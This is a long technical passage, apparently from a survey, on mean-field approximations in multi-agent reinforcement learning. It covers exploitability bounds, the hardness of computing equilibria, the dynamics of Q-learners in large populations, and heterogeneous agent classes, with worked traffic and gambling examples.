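There can be several equilibria. If agents earn more at whichever of two options the majority picks, then everyone choosing option 1, everyone choosing option 2 and an even split are all equilibria.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a classic traffic example by Arthur Pigou to contrast equilibrium with the planner's optimum. Drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, and road B always takes one hour. Road A is faster whenever x is below 1, so the only equilibrium has everyone on road A, and every trip takes an hour. A planner would minimise the average time,

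x·x + (1 − x)·1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.75 hours. Selfish drivers therefore spend a third more time on the road than they need to. Each driver on road A slows down all the others there, and the planner counts this delay but the driver does not.

### Exploitability

Let J_N(π′, π) be the expected return of one agent who follows π′ while the other N − 1 agents follow π. The exploitability of π is the most that an agent can gain by deviating alone:

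max_{π′} J_N(π′, π) − J_N(π, π).

If no agent can gain by deviating alone from the common policy π, then π is a Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game. If no agent can gain more than ε this way, π is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Suppose N drivers follow the planner's policy and each tosses a coin to choose a road. A driver who always takes road A instead saves 1/4 − 1/(4N) hours on average, so the policy's exploitability is nearly a quarter of an hour when N is large. The equilibrium policy's exploitability is exactly zero for every N, because a driver who switches from road A to road B still needs an hour.

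In a finite population, the limit policy is usually only approximately an equilibrium. Suppose road A takes 1/2 + x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, and road B always takes 1 hour. In the limit equilibrium half the drivers are on each road, which they can achieve by each tossing a coin. If N drivers do this, a driver who takes road A adds to the congestion there and needs 1 + 1/(2N) hours on average. Always taking road B instead of tossing a coin therefore saves a driver 1/(4N) hours on average, or 0.0025 hours when there are 100 drivers.

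Now suppose that the delay on road A rises three times as fast once more than half of the drivers are on it. The limit equilibrium is the same, but a random surplus of drivers on road A now adds more delay than an equal shortage removes. A driver who always takes road B saves 0.025 hours when there are 100 drivers and 0.0020 hours when there are 10,000, so the exploitability shrinks like 1/√N. As with the value gap, a kink at the equilibrium causes the slower rate. In the smoother trading game of *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026), where n traders start with no holdings, the limit strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order 1/n.

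If states are unbounded, a few agents in extreme states may gain a lot by deviating, even when nearly everyone else would gain little. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) therefore adds a weaker notion of approximate equilibrium that excludes agents whose states lie outside a ball whose radius grows with the population.

### Why a lone deviator gains little

Let μ be the path that π produces in the limit, and let V(π′; μ) be the limit return of an agent who follows π′ against this fixed path. The proof by Yardim and colleagues rests on two comparisons:

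|J_N(π, π) − V(π; μ)| ≤ C/√N,

|J_N(π′, π) − V(π′; μ)| ≤ C′/√N for every π′.

The first is the value gap of a common policy, and the second concerns the deviator. As noted with the error recursion, one agent's deviation adds only order 1/N to e_t, the expected ℓ1 distance between μ^N_t and μ_t, so e_t is still of order 1/√N over a fixed horizon.

This error affects the deviator in two ways. The deviator's reward depends on the distribution, and an error of size e_t changes it by at most L_r·e_t, where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward. The error also changes the deviator's transition probabilities, so the deviator's own state gradually departs from its limit law. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step t is off by at most

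L_r·e_t + ½K_μ(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{t−1}),

where K_μ again measures how strongly the distribution affects transitions. Neither constant depends on π′, so one bound covers all possible deviations.

If π is an equilibrium policy, no π′ does better than π against μ. Hence

J_N(π′, π) ≤ V(π′; μ) + C′/√N ≤ V(π; μ) + C′/√N ≤ J_N(π, π) + (C + C′)/√N,

and the exploitability is at most (C + C′)/√N. If an algorithm has found only an approximate equilibrium, in which an agent could still gain δ in the limit model, this argument adds δ to the bound. There is thus little point in making δ much smaller than 1/√N.

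Guo and Laurière prove a version without a rate. It requires rewards only to be continuous, but it assumes that transitions don't depend on the population and that the deviator reacts only to the time and its own state. A deviator who watches everyone else could also exploit random fluctuations, for example by avoiding a road that happens to be crowded. Under Lipschitz conditions this doesn't change the rate, because the fluctuations are of order 1/√N and so is their effect on the deviator's rewards and transitions.

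The theorem shows that a limit equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium among N agents, but the converse can fail. Guo and Laurière point to known counterexamples in which equilibria of finite games do not approach a limit equilibrium. Threats can cause this. Ten agents who observe each other can cooperate because they would all punish a defector. In the limit model, a lone defector leaves the distribution unchanged, so nobody can react.

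### How the bound grows with the horizon

For a horizon of H steps, Yardim and colleagues bound the exploitability by a term of order

H²(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N),

or H³/√N if L = 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the population map. The three powers of H have separate causes. The error e_t can contain the sampling errors of up to H steps, the deviator's own state can drift over up to H steps, and the return adds up H rewards. One power of H becomes 1/(1 − L) if L is below 1, and the bound grows exponentially with H if L is above 1.

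The constants in the bound are large. With two states, ten steps, L = 1, L_r = 0.5, K_μ = 0.2 and rewards between 0 and 1, about 84,000 agents are needed to guarantee an exploitability below 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible return. The bound is much better if the population affects rewards but not transitions, because sampling errors then don't accumulate and the exploitability is at most of order H/√N.

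For stationary equilibria, the bound is of order (1 − γ)^(−3)/√N, with 1/(1 − γ) replacing H. This bound holds when the population map never increases the distance between two distributions. Otherwise, the error can shrink more slowly than 1/√N. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 1,000. The highest possible return also rises tenfold, so keeping the same relative accuracy takes 10,000 times as many agents.

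Garrido-Merchán points out that most benchmarks for multi-agent learning have between 2 and 25 agents. For these values of N, 1/√N is between 0.7 and 0.2 before multiplying by a constant, so the theorem's guarantee is too weak to be useful. The limit policy may still work well in such small groups. For example, when road A takes 1/2 + x hours, 25 drivers who follow the limit policy could each save only 0.01 hours by deviating.

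### When only some agents act

The models so far assume that every agent acts at every step, but in a cloud-computing system or a taxi fleet, many agents are busy or waiting at any moment. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Yang, 2026) lets a batch of B agents act at each step while the other N − B change state passively. Methods based on the neighbours' mean action don't apply directly, because an idle agent has no action to average. Yang instead uses the population distribution, which still includes the states of idle agents.

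The theorem bounds the exploitability by C/√N for any batch size with

α = (B/N)(ρ + L_P) + (1 − B/N)(ρ₀ + L₀) < 1.

Here ρ is the largest change an active agent's current state can make to the probability of any event at the next step, and L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the agent's transition probabilities. ρ₀ and L₀ are the same quantities for idle agents. α has the same role as L in the error recursion, so the condition means that old errors fade.

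The proof doesn't establish Yang's claim that C does not depend on B, because its constant contains the factor (2 − α)/(1 − α), and α depends on B. If idle agents stay where they are, then ρ₀ = 1 and L₀ = 0, so 1 − α equals (B/N)(1 − ρ − L_P). With one active agent per step, the factor grows in proportion to N, and the bound grows like √N instead of shrinking. The problem does not arise if B is a fixed fraction of N.

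The 1/√N rate itself may well hold for small batches. The proof charges every step with the randomness of N moving agents, although only B of them move. In the conformity example, let one randomly chosen agent pick again at each step while the others keep their last pick. The long-run variance of the share at option 1 is then

1 / (4(N(1 − a) + a)).

For 100 agents with a = 0.5, this gives a standard deviation of 0.070, compared with 0.058 when all agents pick at once. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, but the constant depends on the batch size.

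Yang's first test is a resource-selection game. Agents arrive in batches and choose permanently among five resources worth 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and each resource loses value with the square of the share of agents using it. With 100 agents, the learned policy earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent at every batch size from 1 to 100. A short-sighted policy, in which each agent takes the best resource at the moment, earned 1.107 when agents chose one at a time, but 0.5 when all chose at once, because they crowded onto the same resource.

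These earnings don't show how close the policy is to an equilibrium. If the final shares determine the rewards, an infinite population of selfish agents who choose simultaneously earns 1.109 each in equilibrium, while a planner could get them 1.17. A policy that earns 1.158 is better for the group than the equilibrium, but may leave individuals with more to gain by deviating.

To measure the decay with N, Yang let agents choose one at a time. The standard deviation of average earnings across runs fell from 0.016 for 10 agents to 0.001 for 2,000. The ℓ1 error in the predicted distribution fell from 0.019 for 50 agents to 0.003 for 2,000, a factor of about 6.3, as expected from 1/√N scaling. Both quantities measure fluctuations, and Yang did not measure exploitability itself.

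In the second test, agents queue repeatedly for five servers over 80 steps. The best server has the smallest capacity, and a server slows to a fifth of its speed when its queue exceeds its capacity. With 50 agents, the learned policy earned 8.29 per agent and the short-sighted one earned 6.38. With 100 agents, they earned 4.59 and 3.80. With 150, the learned policy's lead fell to 10%. This test compares only rewards and doesn't measure a rate of decay. The sudden drop in server speed breaks the theorem's Lipschitz condition.

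*Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous–Time Finite State Space Games* (Grassi, 2026) studies agents who act at independent random times in continuous time. The thesis proves that limit equilibria approximate those of the finite game to any desired accuracy once N is large enough, but gives no rate. In its simulations, the population distribution approached its limit at the rate 1/√N.

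### A good approximation can be hard to compute

These theorems assume someone has already found the limit equilibrium. Its size doesn't depend on N, but finding it can still be hard when there are many states.

The relevant class, PPAD, contains problems that are guaranteed to have a solution but for which no efficient general method is known. Its defining problem concerns a huge network of one-way links in which every node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, but following the links may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it efficiently. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly, and researchers conjecture that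 no such algorithm exists.

*Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) gives the standard example, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in a two-player game where each player has a table of payoffs. Finding fixed points of continuous maps is equally hard, as *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) notes. A mean-field equilibrium is a fixed point, so finding one might be just as hard, and Yardim and colleagues prove that it is in three cases.

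For stationary equilibria, even the consistency condition is computationally hard. Finding a distribution that a fixed policy leaves approximately unchanged is PPAD-complete. The proof encodes a circuit in the population. The share of agents in each state represents the value on one wire, and the transition probabilities implement the arithmetic gates. The circuit may contain loops, so a stationary distribution has to satisfy all its gates at once.

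Over a finite horizon, consistency is easy to achieve because one can compute the path step by step. But finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two steps and transitions that don't depend on the population.

It remains so if rewards are also linear in the distribution. The proof starts from any two-player game and gives half of the population the role of player 1 and the other half the role of player 2. Each agent's first action moves it to a state that represents one of its player's strategies. At the second step, the agent earns the average payoff of that strategy against the other half of the population. The shares of agents in each state within a half act as that player's mixed strategy, so an equilibrium of the population is an equilibrium of the two-player game. In this linear case, the required accuracy ε is part of the input, and an algorithm whose running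 time grows only polynomially with 1/ε could still exist.

An accurate limit model can therefore still have an equilibrium that is hard to find. With two steps and transitions that don't depend on the population, the agents move independently and the limit model is at its most accurate, but finding its equilibrium can be as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game.

### Conditions that make the equilibrium computable

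The simplest method is to compute the best response to a distribution, then the distribution that results from it, and repeat. This fails when road A takes 1/2 + x hours. If everyone is on road A, road B is faster, so everyone switches. Road A is then faster, so everyone switches back.

Better methods exist under monotonicity, the crowding condition from the central limit theorem for games. One is fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of all past distributions. In the road example, this average settles at an even split. Yardim and colleagues report that if transitions also do not depend on the population, the error of an idealised continuous-time version of fictitious play falls like one over the running time. However, these conditions exclude many games that reward conformity, as well as epidemics.

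Some congestion games are also potential games, in which equilibrium can be found by minimising a single function. Pigou's drivers behave as though they jointly minimised x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1. The planner instead minimises x² + (1 − x).

A second condition is contraction. If each round of the loop shrinks distances by a fixed factor, the loop converges to a unique equilibrium, just as repeated rounds of the Bellman equation converge to its solution. Guo and Laurière prove this for games in which the best response is always unique and changes little with the distribution, an assumption they call restrictive. With finitely many states and actions, the theorem covers only games in which one policy is best whatever the others do. This is because a unique best response must be deterministic, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a best response that never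 jumps must be the same against every distribution.

Regularisation removes the jumps by changing the objective. A common form adds a bonus of τ times the entropy of the policy, which rewards randomness. Drivers then choose road A with probability

1 / (1 + e^((c_A − c_B)/τ)),

where c_A and c_B are the travel times. In both road examples, a change in x now changes the response by at most 1/(4τ) times as much, so the loop is a contraction if τ is above 1/4. In games with longer horizons, many guarantees also require the population map itself to be a contraction under every policy.

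Regularisation introduces a bias that remains however large the population is. With τ = 0.3, the loop finds the correct even split when road A takes 1/2 + x hours, but only because that example is symmetric. In Pigou's example it puts 72% of drivers on road A instead of all of them, and a driver who always takes road A saves 0.079 hours in the limit. Lowering τ to 0.1 reduces this saving to 0.027 hours, but the response can then change by up to 2.5 times the change in x, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

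## Agents that are still learning

So far, every agent has followed a fixed policy, even if that policy was learned beforehand. While agents are still learning, their policies change with experience, and two agents in the same situation can behave differently because chance has given them different experiences. The mean-field approach still works if each agent's state includes what it has learned. For a Q-learner, this is its Q-table, which contains its estimated return for every pair of state and action. The empirical measure then gives weight 1/N to each agent's current state and table. The agents are still exchangeable as long as they all use the same learning rule, even if their policies differ.

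Such states have many dimensions. With ten states and four actions, a table contains 40 numbers, and the worst-case W₁ error shrinks only like N^(−1/40). However, agents' tables usually affect other agents only through an average, such as the share that chooses each action, and the error in a fixed average is still of order 1/√N.

### One Q-learner in a crowd

Hu, Leung and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (2019), studied a case without environmental states. In each round, every agent picks an action, plays it in the same two-player game against m randomly drawn opponents, and receives the average payoff r. It then updates its value for the chosen action a and leaves the others alone:

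Q(a) ← Q(a) + η(r − Q(a)).

The step size η determines how much weight the latest payoff gets. The agent chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, with probabilities

x_a(Q) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(b)),

where a larger β makes it favour high values more strongly. With β = 2 and two actions, an agent that values one action 1 higher than the other picks it 88% of the time.

Q-learning normally adds the discounted value of the next state to the payoff. Hu and colleagues drop this term because the game ends after each round. If they kept it and treated all rounds as one unchanging state, every Q-value would settle higher by the same constant, and the resting policy would not change.

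To find the average motion of an agent's values, let U(a, b) be the payoff of action a against action b, and let x̄ be the average policy in the population. A random opponent plays b with probability x̄_b, apart from a correction of order 1/N because agents don't play themselves. Action a therefore earns ū_a = Σ_b U(a, b) x̄_b on average. Since the agent updates Q(a) only when it picks a, the expected change per round is

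v_a(Q, x̄) = η x_a(Q) [ū_a − Q(a)].

This formula for the mean payoff is correct even for m = 1, because the payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities. Hu and colleagues derive the formula by a Taylor expansion around x̄ and argue that it becomes accurate for large m, but linearity means the expansion has no higher-order terms. A large m only reduces the randomness of the payoff.

The density p(Q, t) of agents with values Q at time t now follows from counting. Draw a small box in the space of Q-values. The number of agents inside changes only because some cross its sides, and if all agents at Q move at speed v, this gives

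∂p/∂t = −Σ_a ∂/∂Q(a) [p v_a(Q, x̄)], with x̄_a = ∫ x_a(Q) p(Q, t) dQ.

A Fokker–Planck equation describes how a density drifts and spreads. The equation here is the special case without spreading, usually called a transport equation. Agents move through the space of Q-values, but two agents with the same Q-values will always have the same Q-values as each other. The equation is nonlinear in McKean's sense because the speed depends on the density through x̄.

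Tracking the agents' policies is not enough, because agents with the same policy can learn differently. With β = 2, agents with values (1, 0) and (2, 1) both pick the first action 88% of the time. If the actions pay 1 and 0, the first agent doesn't change on average. The second overestimates both actions and corrects the first one faster because it plays it more often, so its policy moves towards an even split. Hu, Leung and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, likewise find that the older replicator equation, which describes the policies directly, is inappropriate for large populations of Q-learners.

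The same counting argument works for other algorithms. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) states it for any method in which an agent learns only from rewards and information that all agents share. The theorem assumes that the learned parameters follow a differential equation and that agents with equal parameters receive equal rewards. These assumptions exclude luck, so the theorem assumes the absence of a spreading term rather than deriving it from the size of the population.

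### How well the transport equation fits

The 2019 paper compares the equation with simulations of 1,000 agents who each face either 50 or 999 opponents per round, with η = 0.1 and β = 2. The games are a prisoner's dilemma, a choice of which side of the road to use, a stag hunt and hawk–dove. In plots of the average Q-values and policies, theory and simulation nearly coincide in all four games. They also nearly coincide in the stag hunt for three other starting distributions, which lead to different outcomes.

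The published NeurIPS reviews of the 2019 paper disagree about these tests. One reviewer found the experiments "very convincing", while another found them insufficient and saw no use for the results in designing algorithms. A third asked whether the differential equation holds only for vanishing step sizes. This question is the most important, and it could not be answered by running the tests with either number of opponents, because averaging over 50 opponents already removes 98% of the variance in payoffs that comes from random opponents.

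The 2020 paper tests three learning methods, again with 1,000 agents, on a public goods game, a choice between two computer platforms and the El Farol problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only if it isn't crowded. The equation matches the simulations well, even when the bar's crowding threshold changes twice during a run. It also correctly predicts that Q-learners in the public goods game defect only about 70% of the time in the long run, although defection always gives a higher payoff.

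Hu and colleagues conclude that their approach describes a population of only 1,000 agents well. This holds for the average over many such populations. Both papers average 100 runs, which reduces the population noise tenfold, to the level of a single run with 100,000 agents. The plots therefore don't show how far a single population deviates from the equation.

### Noise that more agents don't remove

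An agent's luck affects its Q-values in two ways. It updates only the action it happens to pick, and its payoff depends on which opponents it happens to meet. Leung, Hu and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning* (2022), calculate the resulting variance of one update. If s_a² is the variance of action a's payoff against one random opponent, the variance of the change in Q(a) is

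C_aa = η² [(ū_a − Q(a))² x_a(1 − x_a) + x_a s_a²/m].

The first term comes from the agent's own choice and the second from its opponents. Changes in two different values have the covariance

C_ab = −η² (ū_a − Q(a))(ū_b − Q(b)) x_a x_b,

because an agent that updates one value leaves the other unchanged. Treating the changes as approximately Gaussian gives a Fokker–Planck equation with a spreading term,

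∂p/∂t = −Σ_a ∂/∂Q(a) [p v_a] + ½ Σ_{a,b} ∂²/∂Q(a)∂Q(b) [p C_ab].

(The published version omits the ½, although the general formula from which it derives includes it.)

C does not depend on N. Even in an infinite population, agents with the same starting values drift apart because their random outcomes differ. This learning noise gives the limit density its width, and it shrinks as the step size decreases. Population noise is the random difference between the empirical measure of N learners and the limit density, and it shrinks as N grows.

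Near a resting point, the Q-values are close to the true payoffs, so the choice term almost vanishes. The opponents' term then gives each Q-value a variance of about ηs_a²/(2m). The standard deviation is about 0.34 when η = 0.1, each agent meets one opponent per round, and the payoff is 0 or 3 with equal probability.

Some of this scatter remains in the population average. Suppose each agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 1.5 and a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. With β = 2, the transport equation predicts that both values settle at 1.5 and that half of the agents gamble at any time. With η = 0.1, only 44% gamble in the long run, however many agents there are. Agents that have been unlucky underrate the gamble and choose it less often, so they take longer to correct their estimates than lucky agents, which overrate it and choose it more often.

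The 44% figure follows from the waiting times. If an agent's probability of gambling is x, it waits 1/x steps on average until its next gamble. The long-run frequency of gambles is therefore one divided by the average of 1/x over the values agents hold just after a gamble. That average is 2.26 instead of 2. The Fokker–Planck equation also gives 44%.

The table shows the RMS error of the transport equation's prediction for the share of agents who gamble at a given step, after a long time.

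| Step size η | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.0075 | 0.0057 |
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0008 |

In the top row, adding agents barely reduces the error, because most of it is a bias of order η. In the left column, taking smaller steps soon stops reducing the error, because most of what remains is population noise.

Leung and colleagues tested their equation on 2,000 agents with m = 1 or 2, where the opponents' term is large. In the stag hunt and hawk–dove games, it predicted the levels at which the average Q-values settled, while the older equation was clearly inaccurate. Their equation was also more accurate than the older one when every agent played against all others, because the noise from each agent's own choices remains.

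In their stag hunt, the long-run share of stag hunters depends on m and reaches the mixed equilibrium of one half only when m is very large. This case is unusually sensitive to noise. With the paper's payoffs and β = 2, if the share of stag hunters rises slightly, agents that have learned the new payoffs raise their own probability of hunting stag by the same amount. Deviations from an even split therefore hardly decay, and even weak noise can change the long-run share a lot.

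### A shared environment that responds to the learners

In a September 2026 model, Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, add a common resource with a level n between 0 and 1. Agents on a network cooperate or defect with their neighbours, and the payoffs depend on n. After every round the resource changes by

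(1/ε) n(1 − n)(θx̄_C − x̄_D),

where x̄_C and x̄_D are the average probabilities of cooperating and defecting, ε sets how slowly the resource responds, and θ sets how much cooperation helps it. If the change would take n below 0 or above 1, n stops at the boundary and stays there.

The speed of the resource's response can decide the outcome. Suppose n = 0.5, θ = 2 and only 10% of agents cooperate. With ε = 10, the resource loses 0.0175 in the first round, and the agents have time to learn. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 1.75, so the resource is gone after one round. Wang and colleagues found such collapses in their calculations, including in a version where agents later learned to cooperate because the depleted environment rewarded it.

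Their equation for the learners is again a transport equation, which omits fluctuations by assumption. The omitted learning noise is considerable at their usual step size of 0.4. If half of the agents cooperate, and cooperation pays 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, then the value of cooperation learned by an agent with four independently choosing neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The equation also omits the slow correction of underrated actions, because every agent in it updates an action's value at the population's average rate x̄_a instead of its own rate x_a(Q).

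Even so, the RMS error over a trajectory was only on the order of 0.01 for the average probability of cooperation and for the resource. Wang and colleagues compute this error for each run before averaging, so unlike the earlier comparisons it includes population noise. On four kinds of network, the error generally fell as the population or the number of neighbours grew. The errors from the step size and the common update rate don't depend on N, so the total error should level off in still larger populations.

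### Many agents, small steps and long times

The result can depend on the order in which we take the limits of many agents (large N), small step size η, and many steps. If N grows first, with the step size and the number of steps fixed, the density of learners becomes deterministic, but the full learning noise still affects how it evolves. If η then goes to zero and the number of steps grows like 1/η, the density follows the transport equation. Each step moves an agent's values by an average of order η and adds a variance of order η². Over 1/η steps, the average motion accumulates to order 1 and the variance only to order η, so an agent strays from its deterministic path by about √η.

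*Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen, 2026) extends this analysis to agents whose environment has several states. The states change at a rate that doesn't depend on η, so for small steps they reach their long-run frequencies before the Q-values move much. One can then calculate the average motion of the Q-values as if the states always occurred at those frequencies. In a simulated prisoner's dilemma with two states, the frequencies settled within one time step. The approximation worked well for step sizes below 0.001.

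That simulation had only 100 agents, yet the curves of their average policies were nearly identical from run to run because the step size η was only 0.001. A Q-value averages roughly the last 1/η payoffs, so the average policy of N agents fluctuates by about √(η/N), much less than the fluctuations of about 1/√N in the actions they take. In the gambling example with η = 0.001 and 100 agents, the average probability of gambling has a standard deviation of 0.0017, while the share of agents that gamble has a standard deviation of 0.05.

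The separation of speeds is harder to use if agents follow the ε-greedy rule, which takes the highest-valued action except for occasional random choices. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes how this rule divides the space of all agents' Q-values into regions where the policies are constant. Unlike under the Boltzmann rule, the policies jump at the border between two regions, so the Lipschitz condition behind the 1/√N rate fails there.

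Small noise can accumulate over long times. In Cross learning, one of the algorithms to which Hu and colleagues apply their theorem, an agent stores only its probabilities of choosing each action. Suppose that each step moves these probabilities a fraction θr of the way towards always repeating the last action, where r is the reward and θ the step size. Suppose also that there are two actions, both with reward 1, and that an agent chooses the first with probability q. Under the transport equation, an agent that starts at q = 1/2 stays there forever. In the algorithm, however, q changes randomly, and the expected value of q(1 − q) falls by a factor of 1 − θ² per step. With θ = 0.1, it has fallen by more than 99% after 500 steps. Nearly every agent then chooses the same action almost every time, with about half favouring each action. The share choosing the first action is still one half, but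 the density has moved from q = 1/2 to near q = 0 and q = 1.

Agents learn in about 1/θ steps and form these habits in about 1/θ² steps. The transport equation is therefore a good approximation while they learn, but it does not describe individuals correctly over the period in which these habits form, even in an infinite population.

Population noise can accumulate too. In the side-of-the-road game, with η = 0.1 and β = 2, a small lead for one side grows by 5% per step. The lead takes about 70 steps to grow from order 1/√N to order 1 with 1,000 agents, and about 140 with a million. Making the population a thousand times larger therefore only doubles how long the even split remains a good prediction.

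The two kinds of noise in a model can also vanish for separate reasons. In *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020), cooperators and defectors replace each other one at a time, and a parameter changes by reinforcement learning. The random term in the equation for the share of cooperators is proportional to 1/√N, so it shrinks as the population grows. The parameter's convergence follows from stochastic approximation, a theory of noisy updates whose steps shrink over time.

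### Two learning rates, two solutions

In all these models, agents respond to the distribution of a real population. An algorithm that searches for a mean-field solution can instead store an estimate of the distribution and update it at a chosen rate. Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues do this in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms* (2024), using the experience of one representative agent. At each step, the estimate μ moves a fraction ρ_μ of the way towards the agent's new state, and the Q-value of the latest state and action moves a fraction ρ_Q of the way towards its new target.

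If ρ_μ is much smaller than ρ_Q, the Q-values settle while μ barely changes, so they describe the best response to a fixed distribution. μ then slowly moves toward the distribution that this response produces. If both stop changing, they satisfy the two conditions for a mean-field game equilibrium. If ρ_μ is much larger than ρ_Q, the distribution adjusts fully to each policy before the Q-values change, so the algorithm can compare policies by their effect on the whole population, as the planner's problem requires.

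The proof showed that the ratio of the rates isn't enough by itself. Suppose each agent can pollute at no direct cost or stay clean at a cost of 0.6, and everyone also bears a cost equal to the share y of polluters. Staying clean then costs 0.6 + y and polluting costs y. If the algorithm uses one estimate of y for both actions, polluting always looks better by 0.6, however quickly the estimate adjusts. But the planner has to compare everyone staying clean, at a cost of 0.6, with everyone polluting, at a cost of 1. Angiuli and colleagues therefore store a separate distribution for each state-action pair. Each describes the population that would result if everyone took that action in that state and otherwise followed the current policy.

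For the same reason, learning slowly doesn't make real, independent agents solve the planner's problem. The distribution around them adjusts quickly compared with their Q-values, but each agent experiences both actions in the same population, so in the pollution example they learn to pollute.

The theorem requires both rates to go to zero, slowly enough that the sums of the steps diverge but fast enough that the sums of their squares converge. This removes the learning noise that constant steps would leave. The rates can be powers of the number of visits n, such as ρ_Q = n^(−0.55) and ρ_μ = n^(−0.85) for the game. The two speeds then separate only gradually, with the Q-values moving 8 times as fast as the distribution after 1,000 visits and 63 times as fast after a million.

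Other assumptions are stronger. The probability of moving from any state to any other in one step must be large compared with the population's influence on transitions. For the game, Angiuli and colleagues also assume that the slow dynamics of the distribution have one resting point that attracts all starting distributions. They can prove this when the policy responds smoothly enough to the Q-values, but a very smooth policy is far from optimal. For the planner, they assume a unique optimal policy that never randomises, which excludes Pigou's roads, where the best plan splits the drivers.

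### Learning from one finite population

Many algorithms for mean-field games assume a simulator that can place the population in any distribution. A real population can't be reset like this, and its agents see only their own history. In *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (2023), Yardim, Cayci and colleagues let N agents learn from a single continuous run of the finite game. The agents keep their policies fixed for a while so that the population settles and each agent can estimate its Q-values under stable conditions. They then shift probability towards the actions with higher values and repeat.

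Under suitable smoothness and regularisation, this update is a contraction, and its fixed point is the equilibrium of the regularised game. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agents need on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε + O(1/√N) of this equilibrium. Further learning reduces ε but not the 1/√N term, and the two are similar in size after on the order of N steps. A version in which every agent updates its own policy from its own data also has a finite-sample guarantee.

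A planner can also learn from a finite population. Carmona and Laurière analyse policy gradients in a model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Each agent's action depends linearly on its deviation from the population mean, with coefficient K, and on the mean itself, with coefficient L. They prove convergence to the best coefficients in three settings: when the planner knows the model, when it has a simulator of the infinite population, and when it has only a simulator of N agents. In the last two settings, the planner estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the coefficients and observing the cost.

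The problem splits into two parts, because K affects only the deviations and L only the mean. This makes the effect of a finite population easy to calculate in one dimension. Suppose the individual noise has variance σ² and the common noise has variance σ₀². With N agents, the noise in the deviations has variance σ²(1 − 1/N), and the noise in the mean has variance σ₀² + σ²/N, since the individual shocks don't cancel completely. Each part of the expected cost is proportional to its noise variance, if the starting positions vary in the same way. With 100 agents and σ² = σ₀², the cost of the deviations is therefore 1% lower than in an infinite population, and the cost of the mean is 1% higher. The best K and L are the same as in an infinite population, so the planner should still learn the same policy.

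Random errors in the measured costs remain, and estimating a gradient magnifies them. If two measured costs each have an error of 0.01 and the planner compares coefficients 0.2 apart, the estimated slope has an error of about 0.07. A smaller gap between the coefficients increases this error, while a larger gap makes the slope estimate less local.

Agents whose policies depend on the distribution also have to find out what it is. If they can exchange messages only with their neighbours in a communication network, they can estimate it by repeated averaging. Each agent starts with a list that has a 1 for its own state and a 0 for every other state. In each round, it replaces its list with the average of its own and its neighbours' lists. The average of all the starting lists is μ^N. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, each round leaves this average unchanged, so on a connected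 network every agent's list approaches μ^N.

How fast the error shrinks depends on the network. For 100 agents on a ring, it takes about 1,750 rounds to reduce the slowest-fading error tenfold. If each agent has four randomly chosen neighbours instead, it takes about 20. The agents' states change during these rounds, so messages have to travel much faster than the states change.

Agents can average their Q-values in the same way, which reduces learning noise because it averages out the randomness in individual agents' payoffs. In the gambling example with η = 0.1, the bias of 0.058 would almost disappear if 10,000 agents shared one estimate based on the average payoff of everyone who gambled. The remaining error would come mainly from the finite number of agents and would shrink as 1/√N.

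## Unequal agents, sparse networks and shared randomness

The 1/√N rate assumes identical agents who each interact with the whole population and are subject to independent randomness. The first assumption fails when a ride-hailing company runs several kinds of vehicle, the second when people catch infections from only a few contacts, and the third when a heatwave changes every household's electricity use at once. In each case, the error depends on some number other than N.

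### A few classes of agents

Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the population into K classes of sizes N_1, …, N_K. Agents are exchangeable only within their class, and the limit model has one distribution per class. Under Lipschitz conditions like those for identical agents, the value gap depends on what the agents respond to. If they respond to the distribution within each class, it is of order

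(√|S| + √|A|) · (1/√N_1 + … + 1/√N_K).

If they respond to the joint distribution of classes and states, in which every agent has weight 1/N, it is of order

(√|S| + √|A|) · (√N_1 + … + √N_K)/N.

For a fleet of 10,000 ordinary taxis and 25 wheelchair-accessible vans, the sum in the first formula is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, nearly all of it due to the vans. The corresponding factor in the second formula is 105/10,025, or about 0.01.

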